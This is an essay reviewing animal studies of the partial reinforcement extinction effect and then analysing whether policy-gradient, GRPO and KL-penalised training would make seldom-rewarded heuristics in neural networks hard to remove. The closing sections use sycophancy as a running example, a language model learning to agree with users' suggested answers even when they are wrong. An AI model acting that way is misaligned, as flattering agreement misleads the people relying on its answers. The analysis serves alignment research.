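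Other results are harder to classify. In *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* (2008), pigeons' pecking declined more slowly in extinction when the food hopper and its light kept operating without food. The light may have sustained the pecking as a conditioned reinforcer or only reduced generalization decrement.

The distinction between rewarding and signaling is also uncertain for food. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, a theory paper from 2024, describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which pigeons that had just earned food in one place had to go to another for more. The birds learned to switch, although a simple strengthening account predicts that food would make them repeat what they had just done. The paper reports similar results with children. If food can guide behavior in this way, showing that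 a buzzer does so would not prove that the buzzer works differently from a primary reinforcer.

The disagreement matters less for durability than it might seem, because on either account the rat presses for the buzzer and an experimenter can measure how long it continues. But the observing experiments show that a signal's value can raise the rate of responding without making it more persistent, so a high total of responses in extinction is poor evidence that the signal was durable.

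### One long test or several short ones

The timing of the test also affects the result. In one experiment, 160 rats received 120 pairings of white noise with food and then had access to two levers, one of which produced the noise. Some had a single 60-minute test, while others had four separate 15-minute tests. In the single test, pressing had died out by the end of the hour. Rats with spaced tests in the first week after training were still pressing at a high rate at the end of the fourth session, after the same 60 minutes of testing. Their pressing died out only in a final session two weeks after training.

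Spacing probably helps because extinguished behavior often recovers during a rest. The noise lasted this long without any intermittent pairing. Hallonquist's signals for brain stimulation kept increasing the rats' pressing over ten daily sessions, but the spacing may have helped as much as the 50 percent pairing. A signal that seems to fade within minutes might have lasted for weeks if the experimenter had presented it a little at a time.

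### What the older experiments counted

Most experiments on rarely paired signals measured choices or presses in a test of fixed length. Few report the starting rate needed to calculate a proportional decline, but one can sometimes estimate how many expected rewards the animals missed.

In Klein's 20-trial test, a rat trained with food on every run could miss up to 20 expected rewards, but a rat trained at 20 percent could miss only about four. Comparing them after equal numbers of missed rewards means setting the second rat's entire test against the first rat's first four visits to the old box. The rats trained at 20 percent may therefore have preferred the old box only because extinction had barely begun for them. By the same count, in the experiment by D'Amato and colleagues, the thirtieth visit of a rat trained at 50 percent corresponds to the fifteenth visit of a rat trained at 100 percent.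 The difference in the last 15 trials came from comparing the two groups at the same trial number.

In Divak and Elliott's study, rats that could run to only one arm took equally long to stop whether that arm had always or only sometimes held food. If "equally long" means a similar number of runs, the rats whose arm had always held food had missed more expected rewards by the time they stopped, so that arm was more durable when persistence is counted in missed rewards.

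Fort's figures allow a similar calculation for the children. Those who had received candy after every light produced the training light about 49 times in the test, so they missed about 49 expected candies. Those trained with an unreliable light at 20 percent produced it about 116 times, but only a fifth of those lights would have brought candy in training, so they missed about 23. The group trained with an unreliable light at 60 percent missed about 42, and the four groups with reliable lights missed between 76 and 116. The group with the rarest pairing had the strongest preference for the training light but missed the fewest expected candies.

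This ranking is no more conclusive than the original one. Fort stopped the test after ten minutes, when many children were still pressing, so the figures show how many missing candies the children had encountered, not how many it would have taken to make them stop. Finding that out would require continuing the test until the children in every group stopped pressing, preferably over several days.

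## Why would rarer pairing slow extinction?

After food stopped, Gibbon, Farrell and colleagues' pigeons kept pecking a rarely paired light for more presentations than a reliably paired one, but not for more missed rewards. The simplest learning rule, which moves a signal's value a tenth of the way toward 1 after food and toward 0 after none, predicts neither result. Harris and Bouton (2020), in *Pavlovian conditioning under partial reinforcement*, describe such trial-by-trial increases and decreases as a core feature of Allan Wagner's models and others like them. Under this rule, a signal that always preceded food has a value of about 1.0 when the food stops and takes 22 unrewarded presentations to fall below 0.1. A signal that preceded food a fifth of the time starts at about 0.2 and takes only 7.

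The rule also fails to predict slower extinction for the unreliable signal on other measures. Under the rule, both signals lose 10 percent of their remaining value with each presentation. The reliable signal lasts for 22 missed rewards and the unreliable one for 1.4. For the unreliable signal to last 22 presentations, each one would have to remove only about 3 percent of its remaining value. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a missing reward might have so much less effect on an animal that is used to missing it.

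### Telling extinction from training

Mowrer and Jones offered one reason in 1945. According to *Resistance to Extinction*, they saw extinction as learning to distinguish the present situation, in which responding produces nothing, from the earlier one, in which it produced the outcome. An animal that always got food can tell the difference at once, but the change is less noticeable to one that often went without.

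Bitterman, Feddersen and Tyler applied this idea, called the discrimination hypothesis, to conditioned reinforcers in 1953. It predicts different results for reliable and unreliable signals, and Fort's experiment with kindergarten children helps to show why. Children trained with the unreliable light at 20 percent saw 60 of their 75 lights without candy, so a light without candy in the test resembled most of their training. Children trained with a reliable light at 20 percent were just as used to pressing for nothing, but they had never seen the light without candy. For them, the first light of the test already differed from training, as it did for children who had received candy after every press. Rarer reward should therefore make an unreliable light remain reinforcing for longer but make little difference to a reliable one.

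A further test could use the groups trained with two colors. If every press turned on the color that had meant no candy, the test would resemble a run of bad luck in training, and the children should keep pressing. If every press turned on the candy color, the change from training would be obvious, and they should stop sooner. But if the candy color is rewarding in itself, the children should press longer for it. Fort let the children choose between the colors, so the experiment did not make this comparison.

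A well-known objection to the discrimination hypothesis comes from experiments that Hilton recounts. In 1962, Theios and Jenkins each gave animals a long period of continuous reward between intermittent training and extinction. If the PREE depended on the contrast between the last rewarded trials and the first unrewarded ones, it should have disappeared, but it survived almost intact. A defender can reply that extinction still resembled an earlier part of training. Hilton thought this looser version explained too much, because a theorist can always find a similarity after seeing the effect.

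### Inferring that the rewards have stopped

One way to make the idea more exact is to calculate how strongly a run of omissions suggests that the rewards have ended. Suppose an observer starts out believing that there is a 1 percent chance of this. If the rewards are still available and follow each signal with probability p, the chance of n omissions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the rewards have ended, n omissions are certain. After n omissions, the odds that the rewards have ended are therefore

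(0.01 / 0.99) × 1 / (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows how many omissions it takes for the odds to reach at least even, and how many rewards would normally have come in that time.

| Pairing probability | Omissions | Expected rewards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 7 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 21 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 44 | 4.4 |

As pairing falls from 50 to 10 percent, the number of omissions rises more than sixfold, while the number of missed rewards rises by only about a quarter, then levels off at about 4.6 with still rarer pairing. This comes close to an explanation that *Affective–associative two-process theory* credits to Gallistel and Gibbon and to Nevin, in which an animal's persistence depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. On both accounts, rarer pairing can slow extinction without strengthening the association, because each omission is weaker evidence that something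 has changed.

The two accounts disagree about reliable signals. If animals count missed rewards, every signal should lose its effect after the same number of them. The observer in the table gives up on a perfectly reliable signal after one missed reward, and an observer who allows for a 2 percent failure rate gives up after two. Inference therefore predicts some PREE even when extinction is measured in missed rewards. The pigeon data support counting on this point, since pecking declined at about the same speed per missed reward after every pairing probability, including 100 percent.

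The observer's starting belief also matters. If it is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the observer needs 10 omissions to reach even odds when the pairing probability is 50 percent, and 66 when it is 10 percent. An animal that has been through extinction before has reason to start with a higher belief and give up sooner. Hilton cites an apparent example from Pavlov, whose dogs became less resistant with each successive extinction, although a later experiment with a single dog found the opposite.

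In more elaborate models, an animal sorts its experience into situations, or states, that it cannot observe directly. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, explain that a simulated learner built by Redish and colleagues used the time since the last reward to tell states apart and showed the PREE. Courville and colleagues had also argued that intermittent reinforcement makes extinction harder to distinguish from training.

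In these models, when a reliable outcome suddenly stops, the animal may infer a new state and learn that the outcome does not occur there. Responding then falls quickly, but the old association remains intact, so responding can return. If the animal does not infer a new state, each omission weakens the old association. Responding should then fall more slowly but be less likely to return.

Gershman and colleagues tested part of this idea with rats that had received three pairings of a tone with a shock. The next day, every rat heard 24 more tones. One group received no more shocks, a second received five spaced further and further apart (gradual extinction), and a third received five at shrinking intervals. The last nine tones came without shock for everyone. Between the end of extinction and a test a month later, the share of the tone during which rats froze fell from 30 to 22 percent in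 the second group, but rose from 24 to 28 percent in the first and from 27 to 34 percent in the third. In another experiment, two shocks without a tone revived fear much less after gradual extinction, with 32 percent freezing compared with 54 and 56 percent in the other groups.

The occasional shocks came during extinction, so the experiment did not test the PREE. But Gershman and colleagues predicted that if the PREE arises because animals treat training and extinction as a single state, intermittent pairing in the original training should also reduce later recovery. For Zimmerman's buzzer, this means a rat trained with a reliable buzzer might stop pressing within an hour and start again a month later, while a rat trained with an unreliable one might press for days and then stop for good. Which buzzer seemed more durable would depend on when the experimenter tested it.

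### Learning to carry on after a disappointment

Other theories concern what an animal learns to do when a reward is missing. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1928 experiment in which monkeys that expected a banana found lettuce instead. They rejected the lettuce, which they would normally have accepted, and behaved aggressively toward the experimenter. Abram Amsel later based an explanation of the PREE on reactions like this. His definition of frustration, quoted in *Avian Emotions* (Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta, 2019), requires that the animal expect a reward, so an empty box does not frustrate a rat that has never found food there.

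According to Amsel, a rat first learns to expect food at the end of an alley. Empty goal boxes then frustrate it, and after enough of them the alley makes the rat anticipate frustration. On some of these runs the rat finds food anyway, so anticipated frustration becomes a cue to keep running. In extinction every run is frustrating, but the rat has learned to run in that state, unlike a rat that found food every time.

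Amsel's main evidence came from two alleys placed end to end. Rats ran faster in the second alley when they had just found no food at the end of the first. This shows that a missing reward can energize behavior, but not that frustration causes the PREE. A 1966 experiment by Jones, cited by Hilton, suggests that frustration may not be necessary. Jones gave rats their intermittent experience of food in the goal box while they were full, when an empty box should hardly have bothered them, and they still showed the PREE when they were hungry again.

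In E. J. Capaldi's theory, the cue is the memory of previous nonreward. A rat that remembers an empty box and then finds food learns to run when it has that memory. Longer series of empty boxes leave different memories, so the order of the trials matters as well as the proportion that bring food. If food comes on every second trial, the rat never meets two empty boxes in a row during training, so the second empty box in extinction is already new to it. If food comes on a random half of the trials, the rat will sometimes find it after four or five empty boxes and should keep running longer in extinction. An earlier version of the theory relied on physical traces of the last trial, such as food left in the mouth, and could not easily explain why the PREE appears when trials are a day apart. Capaldi's version can, because returning to the apparatus can revive a memory.

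Neither theory applies as directly to a conditioned reinforcer. Zimmerman's rats learned to go for water after a buzzer, even though the water was often missing, and then had to press a bar they had never seen. Frustration or memory would slow extinction only if the habit of persisting carried over to the new response. Amsel's theory also implies that pairing can be too rare. A rat that got water after only 10 percent of buzzers from the start might never expect it enough to be frustrated. Zimmerman reduced the pairing gradually, which would have avoided this problem by establishing the expectation first.

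Seitz and colleagues object more generally that frustration and memory should affect an animal's responding to any signal, so an animal that learns both a reliable and an unreliable signal should persist with either. In a 1999 experiment, Rescorla mixed trials with both kinds of signal in the same sessions, and pigeons still responded longer to the unreliable one. Later studies by Harris, Bouton and others found the same in rats. Many older experiments had found no PREE, or the reverse, when the same animal learned both signals. Those failures are easier to reconcile with Amsel's and Capaldi's theories, but Rescorla's result requires that the animal learned something about each signal separately.

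### Learning not to respond

Seitz and colleagues propose that animals learn two separate links between a signal and a response. Rewarded responses strengthen an excitatory link, and unrewarded responses strengthen an inhibitory one. An unreliable signal already has some inhibition when extinction begins, so each further unrewarded response adds less. Inhibition grows faster for a reliable signal because it starts with none.

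These smaller increases are not enough to produce the PREE. Suppose both excitatory links have a strength of 1, and each unrewarded response moves inhibition a tenth of the way toward 1. For the reliable signal, inhibition rises from 0 to 0.1, so net strength (excitation minus inhibition) falls from 1 to 0.9. If the unreliable signal starts with inhibition of 0.5, inhibition rises to 0.55 and net strength falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Both signals lose a tenth of their net strength, as they do under the simple error-correction rule.

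Two other features of the full model can also slow the unreliable signal's decline. Responses compete with one another, and a link changes only when the animal makes the response, so a signal that prompts fewer pecks loses strength less often. In the simulation, the intermittently rewarded signal produced less responding at the end of training. The PREE appeared when later responding was measured as a share of responding on the first day of extinction.

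Seitz and colleagues tested the idea with four pigeons. Each bird learned to peck a white circle on a screen while one of four colored rectangles was showing. Food was available on every trial with two of the colors and on about a quarter of trials with the other two. With one of the less often rewarded colors, the circle appeared only when food was available, so the birds had little chance to learn that pecking during that color could fail. Food then stopped for every color except one of the two that had always been rewarded.

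Pecking fell more slowly, relative to the first day of extinction, for the ordinary intermittent color than for the continuous one. It fell about as fast for the color with the missing circle as for the continuous one. The theory predicts this pattern, but dividing by the first day influenced the result. Pecking had surged that day for the two colors that then declined faster, and a higher starting point makes a later decline look steeper. Seitz and colleagues acknowledged that the surge largely produced their PREE. The lack of a significant difference between two colors is also weak evidence that they are equal when there are only four birds.

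If rare pairing slows extinction by building up inhibition of a particular response, as the theory holds, it should not do so when an animal makes a new response to get the signal. Zimmerman's rats would have had no inhibition of bar-pressing when the test began, however rarely water had followed the buzzer.

A 1951 experiment by Crum, Brown and Bitterman, which Hilton describes, suggests that response inhibition is not the whole explanation. Rats first heard a buzzer that was paired with shock either every time or only sometimes. They then learned to escape shock without the buzzer, and finally heard the buzzer alone. The rats that had received intermittent pairings took longer to stop making the escape response to the buzzer. They had learned that response only after the pairings, so the unreliable buzzer could not have built up inhibition against it during them.

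### What would separate the explanations?

The table shows, for three kinds of experiment, whether each explanation predicts that an unreliable signal will last longer. In the first, the signals differ in pairing probability but bring the same amount of food per second. In the second, each animal learns both signals. In the third, animals make a new response to obtain the signal.

| Explanation | Equal food per second | Both signals in one animal | New response |
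|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference from omitted trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missed rewards, measured by time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frustration | Yes | No | If persistence carries over |
| Memory of nonreward | Yes | No | If persistence carries over |
| Inhibitory links | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of these theories grew out of experiments in which rats ran down an alley for food. Classical conditioning is closer to how a conditioned reinforcer acquires its value, but early experiments with it showed little evidence of a PREE. Thomas and Wagner gave two groups of rabbits the same number of reinforced eyelid trials, one on a continuous schedule and one at 50 percent, and their extinction curves were almost identical. Hilton counted 13 goldfish experiments from Bitterman's laboratory that produced no convincing PREE, although a similar experiment with another kind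 of fish did produce one.

### Hilton's experiments on fear

In 1967, Wagner, Siegel and Fein measured rats' fear as Hilton did, by how much a signal for shock interrupted bar-pressing for food. They found a PREE, but only if the rats could press the bar during conditioning. Shocks might then have accidentally punished some presses, so the effect may not have come from pairing alone. Hilton tested this by removing the bar during conditioning.

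All the rats received 18 shocks, each at the end of a noise. The intermittent groups also heard 14 noises without shock. Hilton then returned the bar where necessary and counted how many noises without shock it took for pressing to recover.

| Training conditions | Continuous | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| 3-minute noise, no bar | 21 | 66 |
| 3-minute noise, bar present | 54 | 59 |
| 30-second noise, no bar | 68 | 98 |
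| 30-second noise, bar present | 87 | 117 |

The PREE therefore did not depend on accidental punishment. It was largest in a group trained without the bar. Consistent with the discrimination hypothesis, Hilton suggested that the bar's return marked the test as a new situation, especially for rats that had never heard the noise without a shock. On this account, these rats lost their fear quickly, which widened the gap between the groups.

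If rats count missed shocks, the intermittent groups should last about twice as long as the continuous ones. They lasted about three times as long in the first comparison and between 1.1 and 1.4 times as long in the others. With four rats in each group, these ratios are too rough to rule out counting, but they give little support to the idea.

Hilton then varied the order of the trials. In the next table, "mixed" means 14 noises with shock and 14 without, in an irregular order. The suppression ratio is 0 if the noise completely stops the rats from pressing and 0.5 if it has no effect, so lower numbers mean more persistent fear.

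| Training sequence | Suppression ratio in extinction |
|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | |
| 4 shocks, then 14 shocks | 0.22 |
| 4 shocks, then mixed | 0.12 |
| 4 shocks, 20 noises alone, then mixed | 0.05 |
| **Third experiment** | |
| 4 shocks, then 14 shocks | 0.21 |
| 4 shocks, then mixed | 0.12 |
| 4 shocks, 20 noises alone, then 14 shocks | 0.20 |
| 4 shocks, then 1 shock | 0.21 |
| 4 shocks, 20 noises alone, then 1 shock | 0.36 |
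| 20 shocks, then 14 shocks | 0.19 |
| 20 shocks, then mixed | 0.19 |

The second experiment seems to support Capaldi's theory. Rats that had heard 20 noises in a row without shock before the mixed trials stayed afraid for longer, but a control group that waited for the same amount of time did not. The result also fits Amsel's theory if an absent shock brings relief and the rats then learn that relief can come before another shock.

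The third experiment is harder to explain. The same 20 noises did not make fear more persistent in rats that then received 14 shocks in a row, and rats that received only one more shock lost their fear faster. A long run of omissions followed by a shock was therefore not enough to produce persistence. The run increased persistence only when irregular shocks came afterward. Hilton concluded that this result could not refute either theory, because neither was specific enough about how different sequences combine.

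The last two rows bear on how to train a durable conditioned reinforcer. Starting with twenty shocks instead of four eliminated the advantage of the mixed schedule. Together with the results of Theios and Jenkins, this suggests that continuous reinforcement reduces the PREE more when it comes before intermittent reinforcement than after. Neither an animal's overall percentage of reward nor its most recent experience can explain this difference alone. A trainer who follows Zimmerman might therefore need an early period of reliable pairing to establish the signal, but too long a period might be harmful.

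### Does an animal count trials or time?

On some accounts, extinction depends on the rate of reward during the signal, not on whether the signal ever fails. Suppose food follows a 20-second signal every time and a 10-second signal half the time. Both bring food once per 20 seconds of signal on average. If animals track the total time a signal has been on without food, neither signal should keep its effect longer in extinction. If they learn from each failed presentation, the 10-second signal should keep its effect longer.

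Rats seem to learn from trials without food. Haselgrove, Aydin and Pearce (2004) reported that the PREE occurred even when rates of reinforcement were equal. Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, found in four experiments that the proportion of trials with food predicted the number of trials to extinction. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, concluded that the effect came from learning about trials without food, not from the rate of reward. At least for these rats, this rules out the explanation that they count missed rewards by time alone, but they could still be counting them by trials. A plausible reason for counting trials is that an animal cannot be sure a signal has failed until it ends.

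Experiments with mice had a different result. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) trained one group with a signal that lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a sugar pellet, and another with a 10-second signal that ended with a pellet half the time. When the pellets stopped, both groups reduced their visits to the food dish during the signal at a similar speed. A second experiment, in which each mouse learned both kinds of signal, found no partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE).

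The mice had nonetheless learned which signal was reliable. Just after a signal ended without a pellet, they visited the dish more if that signal had always brought food before. They apparently expected food more strongly then, but this did not change how quickly they stopped responding during the signal. Knowing how often a signal fails may therefore not be enough to produce the PREE. The evidence that the groups extinguished equally fast was modest, since the data were only about two or three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Mice do show the PREE in some other procedures, and Sanderson and colleagues could not explain why it was absent in theirs.

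The PREE was also absent in a study of fear, *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, which used pairing probabilities as low as Zimmerman's. Mice received three weak shocks and heard 3, 6 or 30 tones, so that shock followed 100, 50 or 10 percent of the tones. These schedules affected how the mice learned to fear the tone but not how they lost that fear. A comparison of 100 and 50 percent with twice as many shocks found no PREE either. If the mice had behaved like the observer in the earlier calculation, the 10 percent group should have stayed afraid much longer, but three shocks in 30 tones may have taught the mice too little about how often to expect one.

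### Sequences, scarcity and forgetting

Jiao and Harris (2024), in *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, found that learning the order of trials can interfere with the PREE in classical conditioning. This is easier to understand if animals treat omissions as evidence that the schedule has changed. An animal that knows food comes on every second trial needs only two omissions in a row to detect a change, while one that sees the same number of rewards as random needs more. Capaldi's theory, which traces the PREE to learning that reward can follow nonreward, also predicts less persistence after strict alternation, so the finding is evidence mainly against the idea that learning any sequence will slow extinction.

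In *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a University of Sydney thesis, food continued during extinction but at a much lower rate than before. The PREE still appeared, so it does not require reward to stop completely. An inference model can explain this if the animal considers both that food may have become rarer and that it may have ended. The thesis concluded that animals learn both what to expect from each trial and how long to expect to wait for food, which models based only on trials or only on time cannot easily explain. Other results lacked a symmetry expected if persistence depended only on how far learning generalizes from training to extinction.

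The protection from intermittent pairing may also fade while a signal is out of use. The return of extinguished responses after a rest suggests that animals partly lose the memory of the signal's failures. Rescorla found in 2007 that a delay could also reverse the drop in responding that an intermittent schedule causes. If the PREE also depends on remembering failures, a delay before extinction should reduce it, and *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) reports that it does. An unreliable buzzer might therefore have a larger advantage over a reliable one when the test begins immediately after training than when the rat first spends several weeks without hearing either.

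## What do the rules that train neural networks predict for a heuristic that seldom pays?

Neural networks can also learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning, a network acts, a program scores the result, and a learning rule adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make well-scored actions more likely. The score might depend on whether a cleaning robot gets the trash into the bin, or whether a language model's answer is correct. Training can leave a network with heuristics, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For example, a language model might learn to agree whenever a user suggests an answer.

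Training rewards some heuristics almost every time and others only occasionally. If networks showed the PREE, the occasionally rewarded ones might be the hardest to remove. If this conjecture is right, a harmful habit that training had seldom rewarded could be especially hard to train out of a model.

A heuristic is more like a rat's lever-pressing than like the buzzer. The closest counterpart of the buzzer is a situation in which a network has learned to expect reward. Some learning methods store these expectations and correct them after each outcome, much like the simple rule for animals, under which a reliable signal outlasts an unreliable one. The usual methods for training language models adjust the probabilities of actions directly and lead to different predictions.

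### Does reward build heuristics?

The conjecture assumes that reward builds heuristics into a network, as Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He was objecting to the common belief that a network trained with reward will come to pursue reward for its own sake. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash away, the presses strengthen tendencies such as grabbing any trash in the center of view, even if the robot never thinks about the button.

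Turner therefore compared reward to a reinforcement schedule rather than a goal, but did not discuss whether an irregular schedule would ingrain behavior more deeply. Later in 2022, Quintin Pope and Turner applied the same view to people in *The shard theory of human values*, proposing that human values consist of many context-dependent tendencies, or "shards", built up by past rewards.

One objection is that the view holds only for some algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen considers reward the target for a broad range of them. Turner's own essay discusses one of these, value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of a distant reward back to the situations that lead to it. An agent trained this way could seek a large reward it had never experienced. If it learned that a heuristic no longer led to reward, it could also recalculate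 and drop it, whatever the heuristic's reward history. In 2023 Turner limited the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment.

The original essay held that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner also withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The difference matters because several computations may favor the same action, and rewarding the action does not show which of them produced it.

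*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) focuses on how much a network's actions depend on a given computation, which it calls a cognitive pattern. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, uses the same definition for language models. By this standard, training removes a heuristic when the heuristic stops affecting what the network does, even if the computation survives in the weights. Similarly, some of the original learning survives extinction in animals.

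### A single choice

In the simplest case, a network chooses only whether to use a heuristic, and it uses it with probability π. A policy-gradient method lets the network act, then changes the probability of that action according to its advantage, which is the reward received minus the reward expected in that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

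The calculation is easiest in log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)), which are 0 when the network uses the heuristic half the time and rise as it uses it more. If η is the learning rate and A the advantage, using the heuristic changes the log-odds by ηA(1 − π), and not using it changes them by −ηAπ. Let q₁ be the average payoff with the heuristic and q₀ the average payoff without it. Averaging over both actions gives

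expected change in log-odds = ηπ(1 − π)(q₁ − q₀).

This formula depends only on the average reward. A heuristic that yields one point once in every ten uses has the same expected change as one that yields a tenth of a point every time. Irregular rewards make individual updates more variable, but they do not make the heuristic stronger on average.

The formula also depends on how much reward the alternatives bring. A heuristic that works 10 percent of the time will spread if nothing else works, and one that works 90 percent of the time will decline if something else works 95 percent of the time.

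Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and only correct answers earned reward. Models whose suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time did not learn to follow wrong ones. One of three models did at 50 percent, as did two of three at both 75 and 90 percent. Correct arithmetic would have earned more reward than following the suggestions at any of these rates, but following them may have earned more early on, before the models had mastered the arithmetic.

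The factor π(1 − π) helps explain how an early lead can last. It is 0.25 when the network uses the heuristic half the time, but only about 0.01 when it uses it 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. A strategy the network rarely uses therefore becomes more common only slowly at first, even if it is better, and one it almost always uses declines slowly. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, explores these "rich-get-richer dynamics" and how they depend on the strategies a model has when training begins.

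Suppose a network starts out using each of two heuristics half the time in the situations where it applies. One pays 1 point on every use and the other pays 1 point on a tenth of uses, while the alternatives pay nothing. After a period of training, the payoffs change, so that the heuristics earn nothing and the alternatives earn 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives roughly these results:

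| Average payoff in training | Use after 1,080 updates | Further updates to return to 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1,080 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 108 |

The reliable heuristic takes ten times as long to undo, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. If the designer had trained the unreliable heuristic for ten times as many updates, it would have received about as many rewards as the reliable one and also reached 99 percent, so the two would be equally hard to remove. The number of rewards matters here, as it did for the pigeons that learned to peck a lit key.

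### When every action earns nothing

In an extinction experiment, the reward stops, so q₁ and q₀ are both zero and the expected change in the log-odds is also zero. A heuristic that the network used 99 percent of the time stays at about 99 percent, and one it used 88 percent of the time stays at about 88 percent. Since neither heuristic extinguishes, there is no PREE.

If every action's reward falls short of the expected reward by the same amount, the effects on the heuristic cancel on average. Suppose the network uses the heuristic 90 percent of the time and no action is rewarded, but the expected reward, which the method subtracts from the actual one, is still 1. Each use of the heuristic has an advantage of −1 and lowers the log-odds of using it by 0.1η. Every other action also has an advantage of −1 and raises those log-odds by 0.9η. Over ten actions, an average of nine decreases of 0.1η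 offset one increase of 0.9η.

A rat that presses a lever without reward spends effort it could save by resting. A designer can add a similar penalty to a network's training, for instance by reducing a language model's reward for each word it produces. If using the heuristic earns 0.01 less reward than not using it, the expected change becomes −0.01ηπ(1 − π), and the heuristic slowly declines. Its past rewards affect this decline only through π, the level of use it had reached when the rewards stopped. Later training on other tasks could also weaken the heuristic by changing weights it shares with them.

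Soubki and colleagues derived a more general version of the result, which applies to any trait of a model's output. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor. If the test for the trait stays fixed, the change in the trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and this factor. This relation is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. If training leaves every probability unchanged, the factor is 1 for every output, so the covariance is zero and the average stays the same.

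The equation also shows that a heuristic can spread without contributing to reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, Soubki and colleagues gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the better actions tended to have it, and less common when the worse ones did. A heuristic that often precedes reward may therefore spread because of something else in the same answers, and it could stop spreading or disappear when the two no longer occur together.

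### Grading answers against one another

Many language models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes its use in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. He also estimates that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text.

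If a share p of the answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each failed one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of ten answers, the numbers are:

| Successful answers | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum over the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1/3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1/3 | −3 | 3 |
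| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

Successes get the same total credit when one answer in ten succeeds as when nine in ten do. Each success gets nine times as much credit in the first case, but there are only one-ninth as many successes. The larger credit per success is therefore not the special treatment of sporadic rewards that the conjecture needs.

Comparing heuristics gives a different result from comparing groups. GRPO's normalization reduces the advantage of a reliable heuristic but does not reverse it. Suppose a network uses a heuristic in half of a large number of answers and the other answers always fail. If the heuristic always works, the reward difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized difference is 2. If it works a tenth of the time, the difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the normalized difference is about 0.46. The reliable heuristic therefore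 gains about 4.4 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast without normalization.

When all the answers in a group fail, their advantages are zero and the method makes no update, so a complete end to reward again leaves the heuristic in place. Rare successes, however, can have a large effect. If one answer in a group of eight succeeds by luck, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. A heuristic that still works occasionally is therefore strongly reinforced each time it does, which could sustain it. An alternative that works occasionally is reinforced just as strongly each time, so which of them gains depends on their current success rates, not their past ones.

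### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Designers sometimes want a network to earn more reward without changing too much. They can subtract a penalty that grows as its policy, the set of probabilities with which it chooses actions, moves away from the starting one. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If β is the size of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty satisfies

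final log-odds = starting log-odds + (q₁ − q₀)/β.

Suppose the network starts out using the heuristic 1 percent of the time, the alternatives pay nothing, and β is 0.1. The formula gives these levels of use:

| Average payoff of the heuristic | Use after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% |

From the first row to the last, the reward falls by a factor of ten, while the odds of using the heuristic fall by a factor of about 8,000. With this penalty, the network barely learns a heuristic that is seldom rewarded. The heuristic would be easy to remove because the network rarely uses it.

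The penalty also produces something like extinction. If the rewards stop and the penalty remains, the starting policy is the best one, and further training moves both heuristics back toward 1 percent. They follow the same path on average, because each update depends only on the current level of use. The reliable heuristic remains in use for longer because it has to fall from 99.6 to 2.7 percent before it reaches the point where the unreliable one began.

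The numbers depend heavily on the penalty, because only the ratio of reward to penalty matters. With β at 0.01, even the heuristic that yields 0.1 would reach 99.6 percent. A weak penalty can thus let a rarely rewarded heuristic become thoroughly established, but it does not make that heuristic more durable than a reliable one.

### Rare payoffs and rare occasions

A heuristic can earn little reward because it often fails or because the network can seldom use it. Suppose a language model learns to agree with the user's guess, which it can do on every prompt but which works only a tenth of the time. It also learns a shortcut that always works but applies to only a tenth of the prompts, all of one problem type. If each success earns one point, both heuristics earn an average of 0.1 points per prompt when the model uses them at every opportunity.

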